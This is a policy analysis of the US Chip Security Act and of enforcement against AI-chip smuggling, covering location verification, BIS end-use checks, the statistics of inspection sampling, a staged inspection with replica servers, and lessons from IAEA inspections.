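Commerce can set different requirements for different regions and companies, which matters because a signed statement is only as reliable as the company that signs it. A statement may be enough for a large American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia. But a front company with a Texas address could sign the same statement, so Commerce would have to investigate who controls the company. Rehman points out that the audits also have a weakness, because periodic audits could still be announced in advance.

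The June version does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Nor does it direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location checks. It does not ban Commerce from requiring these measures, since the amendment leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged.

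Commerce also would not have to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States. In the Houston case, a seller who believed a front buyer's claim that the chips were for an American customer would have had no duty to equip them with a location verification mechanism. The smuggler would have broken the new law by exporting them without one, but he was already breaking export law. Nvidia might still put the same firmware on every chip, because it cannot know which ones will leave the country.

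### The committee vote and the defence bill

Accounts of the March committee vote differ. Huizenga, in *UNANIMOUS*, reports a vote of 42 to 0, and Congress Docket's *Various Measures* (2026) lists the same count under "Yeas and Nays". Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, in which individual votes aren't counted. The 42 to 0 count is more reliable because it appears in the meeting record. Committees sometimes take a voice vote first and a recorded vote later, which could explain the difference. Bloomberg Government published its article about two hours after the meeting's scheduled start, so it may have done so before the recorded vote.

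By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Lawmakers wanted to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the final bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chip-making equipment.

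Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott supported the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Politico reporting relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that they could release the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. It had not by 4 December, and its final wording could still differ from the June version.

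### Whether it is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review.

It was fair to call a large system "untested", since nobody has published a trial on thousands of chips whose owners had a reason to cheat. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls the available methods for showing where a chip was shipped "mature", but following a shipment is easier than proving where a running chip is.

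The claim that the bill's requirements are "infeasible" is harder to defend. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him telling MIT Technology Review that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster wants the bill to pass, and he says Nvidia never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

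Nvidia has been more guarded in public. It confirmed to Reuters in December 2025 that its monitoring software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether this could prevent smuggling, Newsroom America reports. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview appeared, Nvidia made that software, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for foreign neoclouds. This supports Foster's account that the company can build such a system, but it does not show that Fleet Intelligence would meet the bill's standard of "reliable verification", because Nvidia has not shown that the chip itself signs the timed message.

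Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, written when Cotton introduced the bill, argues that a chip's location means little unless regulators also know who is using it. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is correct for remote access. A location check would have cleared every chip that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba in Malaysia, and BIS would have needed customer records to discover the rentals. But a regulator looking for smuggled chips mainly needs to know whether they have left the permitted country. The article also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale, but one check a day would be enough to reveal a missing server.

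### New weaknesses in the chips

Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute argues that location verification could make AI chips less secure. His first concern is the *trusted execution environment*, a part of the chip that protects data and programs from the rest of the computer and holds the attestation keys. Data-centre customers use it to keep their data secret from the machine's owner. Dalton says opening a network path to it would create a vulnerability and defeat its purpose.

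But H100s and B200s already support remote attestation, and the server's ordinary processor can pass on their signed messages, so the chip does not need its own internet connection. Dalton's argument about the new firmware is stronger. A mistake in firmware that handles secret keys could affect every chip that runs it, perhaps more than a million.

Dalton's second concern is that attackers could overload the landmark servers or interfere with the timing of replies. CSET's study estimates that 39 to 500 of these servers would be needed. An overloaded server would make many legitimate chips appear to stop responding at the same time, which a regulator should recognise as a system fault. Interference on the network can only delay replies, so it would mainly cause false alarms.

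The June version does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but someone still has to decide whether a particular design does. An independent security review before the requirement takes effect would be a better safeguard, and there is time for one in the year before the deadline.

### Privacy, Chinese suspicion and exports

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds to privacy concerns by saying that the check would reveal only a chip's approximate region, not the data or models on it. Chip operators already record more about each chip, including its temperature and power use. The group also says the bill does not permit government surveillance.

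That is too reassuring about the June version, which would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip abroad, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. Such a record would help investigators who find a server in Shanghai identify who last had it, but a foreign bank or ministry could reasonably see it as surveillance. The amendment takes some account of this problem by requiring Commerce to explain how the rules would work in countries that restrict the transfer of data abroad.

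Chinese regulators suspect that American chips contain hidden functions. In July 2025, they summoned Nvidia over the H20 and asked about US location-tracking efforts and other alleged security risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Days later, a senior US official publicly discussed possible software or physical changes to chips. Chow reports that in July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip measures into the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains.

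The June version would also cover lawful exports to China, unless Commerce set a different requirement there. An approved Chinese buyer of H200s might then have to let its chips respond to an American landmark server or let auditors in. Leaving out kill switches is unlikely to satisfy Chinese regulators, because later firmware could add new functions. The regulators could block more purchases in response, which would reduce Nvidia's sales and could send some buyers to the black market.

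Supporters expect location verification to help chip exports. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 draft of the bill, suggests that better detection could allow more flexible controls, with faster and larger shipments to partner countries. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, likewise makes exports conditional on confidence that the chips will not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

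This argument has become stronger since the November rule, because exports of advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries now need licences. BIS could approve exports to a Malaysian data centre sooner if the centre's existing chips responded to location checks every day. But the June version only requires Commerce to include any recommendations for more flexible controls in its report to Congress, so exporters would have to pay for the checks whether or not BIS relaxed its licensing.

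Commerce could waive the requirements only if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security interests. It would also have to find that its other powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips without such checks, and send Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days before the waiver.

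## Inspecting the site

When a chip stops responding to a landmark server and its owner cannot explain why, someone eventually has to look for it in person. Inspectors can also check chips that have never been connected. BIS already visits foreign buyers of all kinds of controlled goods. These *end-use checks* are meant to verify that the buyer is genuine and that the goods are where they should be.

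### How official checks work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can visit a buyer before it decides on a licence application (a pre-licence check) or after delivery, to see the goods (a post-shipment verification). It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, somewhat more than the rough figure of 1,500 a year used earlier. Of these, 54 were pre-licence checks, and the other 97% took place after shipment, when a smuggler would probably already have been paid.

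Analysts in the United States choose most targets, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026). They search export and licensing records for risky shipments, then notify the foreign government, the company or both. An officer arranges the visit through the US embassy, inspects the goods and recommends a rating.

The officer needs the company's permission to enter and the host government's consent to the visit. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and sends its own officials along. These arrangements give a dishonest buyer time to prepare.

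Export control officers stationed by BIS at embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the 2025 checks. There were 12 worldwide in June 2025, according to Axios (2025), which works out at about 135 checks each. Grunewald counts just one for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS wanted to increase the total to 30, and its budget request for 2027 includes 40 officers abroad, Mondaq reports.

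### Refusals and results

A check ends in one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is using the goods as the licence and the rules allow, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the company refused or had disappeared.

If a check comes back unverified, the analyst should put the company on an internal watch list, which flags its future licence applications. The analyst can also nominate it for the public Unverified List. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions for companies on that list, and they need a signed statement from the buyer even for goods that require no licence. In October 2022, BIS announced that if a host government prevented a check, it would give the government 60 days before starting to move the company to the Unverified List, and another 60 before starting to move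 it to the Entity List.

These penalties, like a supplier's sales ban, mainly hurt operators that need to keep buying chips, not front companies that planned only one purchase.

The most recent detailed results cover 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, which mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 38 unfavourable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%), so about a fifth had an unsatisfactory result. The State Department runs a similar programme for arms exports, and just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Officials deliberately pick suspicious shipments, so neither figure is an estimate of how much of all trade is diverted. The figures are also not specific to AI chips.

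BIS often failed to act on its findings. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that analysts never put 15 of the 94 unverified parties on the watch list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked. Adding one company took 706 days. BIS nominated only eight of the 94 for the Unverified List. The auditors also concluded that the bureau had no real way to measure how much the checks improve compliance.

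A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Enforcement Efforts to Combat China's Military-Civilian Fusion Strategy* (2026), covered China and Hong Kong. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 exports to the two for post-shipment checks, about one in 10,000. Of the 642 checks it selected over five years, 99 were still open in its records, and 23 of those never took place. BIS managers learned this from the auditors because their software cannot send reminders about overdue checks. These gaps matter more now that the United States allows some H200 sales to China.

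A 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress every year on end-use checks involving companies on the Entity List and the Military End-User List, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). But a company under investigation may not be on either list. Megaspeed, for example, was added to the Entity List more than a year after BIS agents visited it.

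### A sound inspection

Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure that either BIS or an accredited auditor could follow to inspect data centres. The version below adds a few precautions.

1. **Get the list of serial numbers.** The operator supplies an inventory, a map of its racks and its receiving records. The inspector compares them with the sellers' records, since a dishonest operator would simply leave missing chips off its own list.
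2. **Choose a random sample at short notice.** The inspector should draw the sample from the list and then look for those machines. Picking machines from the racks would be a mistake, because every machine in a rack is by definition present.
3. **Confirm who is in the room.** The operator names its representatives in advance, and the inspector checks their credentials on arrival. A phone call to the employer, on a number the inspector has looked up independently, makes impersonation harder.
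4. **See the machines running.** The inspector examines labels for signs of tampering, opens some of the servers and has them switched on.
5. **Make the chips prove their identity.** Each chip in the sample signs a new challenge, using the attestation described earlier. The inspector should first disconnect the server from outside networks, so that a chip in another country cannot answer in its place.
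6. **Keep the evidence.** Photographs with times and locations go into a BIS database together with the results.

BIS would struggle with the first step today. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, but not how many it still has. Most buyers also don't have to keep inventory logs, although data centres that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" must keep them and report twice a year. Even without a list, an inspector may notice that a building is far too small for the number of chips it supposedly holds.

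BIS has neglected the last step, documenting the check. In the Russia and Belarus audit, analysts had left shipping records or other evidence out of the case system for 111 of the 157 checks the auditors examined. For seven checks, the auditors found no supporting documents, not even the officer's report. If a server later turns up in Shanghai, investigators need to know which serial numbers the officer saw.

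### How many chips to check

An inspector does not have to look at every chip to detect a large diversion. If a share f of the chips is missing, the chance that one randomly chosen chip is present is 1 − f. The chance that n chosen chips are all present is (1 − f)^n, so:

Chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)^n

In the Megaspeed case, 50,000 of 136,000 chips (37%) were unaccounted for. Checking ten chips at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing.

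| Share of chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 7 | 10 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If a small share f of the chips is missing, about 3/f random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1% are missing, that means about 300 checks, whether the site should hold 20,000 chips or a million. Small sites need fewer checks than the formula suggests. If one server out of 100 is missing, 95 checks are enough for a 95% chance of discovering that it is missing.

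Smugglers usually divert whole servers, so once an inspector finds one of a server's chips in place, testing the other seven adds little information. Inspectors should therefore take a sample of servers and test one chip in each. If a test takes ten minutes, checking ten servers takes less than two hours, but checking 300 takes 50 hours. One officer who covers all of Southeast Asia can check ten servers at a site regularly, but can check 300 only rarely.

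If the inspector checks 300 servers and finds them all, he can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the stock is missing. But in a stock of 100,000 B300s, just under 1% is nearly 1,000 chips, worth almost $69 million at legal prices. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing an operator that sends a third of its chips to China than one that secretly sells a few servers.

A missing chip does not prove diversion either, since chips fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If an inspector checked 300 chips from a year-old list, on average one or two would have been replaced, even if the operator were honest. The operator should be able to produce the failed chips or the repair records.

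The formula assumes that the inspector chooses at random from all the chips that should be there and can recognise when one is missing. If Jensen Huang is right that Megaspeed kept Nvidia from looking in all the boxes, the first assumption did not hold there. An inspector should count the chips in any box he is not allowed to open as missing until the operator shows otherwise.

### The staged inspection

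The second assumption allegedly failed in the Super Micro case. By the time the company's compliance staff came to audit Company-1 in August 2025, the real servers had gone to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas.

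They allegedly reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* identifies as a post-shipment verification in December 2025. Beforehand, Willy Sun and another broker unboxed the dummies in a rented warehouse. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, then repacked everything in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them. During the inspection, one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

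Prosecutors describe the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is unclear whether the officials believed what they saw. Sun pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice and conspiracy to defraud the United States, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The plea is consistent with the account of the staged inspection but does not confirm every detail.

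The effect on the arithmetic is easy to see. Let d be the chance that an inspector who examines a replica realises what it is. Then:

Chance of finding at least one missing server = 1 − (1 − f × d)^n

An inspector who only reads serial numbers cannot detect replica servers with genuine stickers, whether he checks ten servers or all of them, because his chance of recognising a replica (d) is zero. If 37% of the servers are missing and have been replaced with replicas, and he recognises one replica in five, checking ten servers gives him a 54% chance of detecting at least one, compared with 99% if he recognised every replica.

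Even 54% may be too optimistic. The formula treats the checks as independent, but the replicas were presumably all alike. An inspector who finds the first one convincing will probably find the tenth convincing too, so a better test helps more than a larger sample.

Switching the servers on would have exposed the dummies, because they did not work. Smugglers could respond by putting cheap working servers in the boxes. These would pass the power test but fail cryptographic attestation, because only the right chip can produce the right signature. Attestation is therefore the most valuable step in the procedure, even if the inspector has time to test only a few servers.

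The servers were supposedly in storage, which complicates the test. An H100 server needs more power than an ordinary wall socket supplies, so the inspector may have to pick several boxes and go with them to a data centre. That could take a day, which is a small burden for a company that has bought $2.5 billion worth of servers.

The other steps would have helped less. A call to the law firm might have exposed the false assistant and given the officials a reason to look more closely. Shorter notice would have left less time to move stickers, but the group already had the dummies from August. Random selection would have made no difference if every box contained a dummy.

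In the Taiwanese case, the order was large enough to require a site visit. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that the defendants knew the named data centre lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers. They allegedly concealed this and had an Nvidia manager tell the company that the required verification was complete, so they did not need to fool an inspector. Before approving the order, Nvidia could have asked for photographs, meter readings and the data centre's own confirmation, and sent someone from outside the sales team to the site.

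### Cameras, walkthroughs and return requests

Travel makes inspections expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald also consider three ways to check chips remotely. The table gives their rating of each method's effectiveness. The cost of a visit is an estimate from Grunewald's auditing proposal.

| Method | Cost | Intrusion | Main weakness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit in person | About $3,000 | High | Replicas can fool an inspector who only reads labels | High |
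| Fixed cameras | Equipment and installation, then little for each check | Mostly during installation | They show the outside of a server | Medium |
| Directed video walkthrough | Staff time on both sides | Moderate | The operator's own staff hold the camera | Medium |
| Random return request | Shipping, secure storage and lost computing time | Moderate | The operator may send a replica or a relabelled chip | High |

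*Fixed cameras* are most useful after an inspector has confirmed that the right chips are in a room, because the cameras can then show that nobody has carried the chips out. They also run when no inspector is expected, which is how surveillance cameras recorded the dummies being prepared.

Operators could tamper with the cameras or replace their footage with AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras that prove their identity cryptographically, each in view of another so that any tampering is recorded. Laser scanners could cover the same area, so an operator would have to deceive two different systems at once. But many data-centre customers will not want a foreign government's cameras near their servers.

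In a *directed video walkthrough*, an employee carries a camera through the building and follows the auditor's instructions, such as to hold up a code, turn left at the next aisle or open a particular rack. Unexpected requests make it hard to pass off a recording as live video, although software that generates convincing video in real time could weaken this protection.

A walkthrough costs little and suits sites where a few chips have stopped responding. However, the Super Micro dummies would have fooled an auditor who only walked through and read the stickers. The auditor should also ask for signed replies from the chips on screen, and time those replies from a nearby landmark server to check that they come from the right region.

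A *random return request* avoids having to judge hardware in someone else's building. BIS picks a serial number and tells the owner to send that chip to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there can examine the chip and test its key before returning it. BIS would need a registry of who owns which chip, and the offices would need secure storage and people who can recognise a fake.

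Owners already have procedures for replacing failed chips, so an occasional request should not disrupt them much. But removing one chip may put a whole server out of use. A B300 server rents for nearly $10,000 a week, so 300 requests that each idled a server for a week would cost owners almost $3 million in lost rent. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could reduce this cost by lending out replacement chips from a reserve.

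The deadline also leaves time to bring a smuggled chip back from China, since Kuala Lumpur is only about four hours by air from the south of the country and a single chip fits in a suitcase. But the smuggler would need his Chinese customer to stop a server and give up a chip the customer had paid for. Requests for several chips at once, from different servers, would make this much harder. Requiring delivery by an established courier also produces a record of where the parcel started.

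### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Several of these ideas come from arms control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, whose control became the basis for limiting nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches nuclear material with cameras in containers that reveal tampering. In Iraq, a United Nations commission installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands to confirm that the stands were not being used for prohibited work.

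Chips are in some ways easier to inspect than uranium, because each one is a separate object with its own number, and recent models have a built-in way to verify their identity. But governments have agreed by treaty to accept visits from nuclear inspectors, and BIS has no comparable agreement covering data centres in Southeast Asia.

In its best-known failure, the IAEA did not detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Avellar and Grunewald explain that one reason was that the agency's early system relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities. Even a careful inspection of this kind can confirm that declared material is in place but miss a programme that the government has hidden elsewhere.

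A chip inspector faces the same problem when an operator has received 8,000 chips but declares only 5,000. The inspector could find every chip in a random sample from the operator's list and still miss the other 3,000, because they were never on it. The sampling formula's result would apply only to the declared chips.

After Iraq, the IAEA began to assess each country as a whole, using a broad range of information about its nuclear capabilities to decide what to inspect. Chip inspectors could similarly combine sellers' records, customs data, electricity use and tips before choosing a site. An operator that had imported far more chips than its power supply could run would then get a visit even if its declared data centres had passed every inspection.
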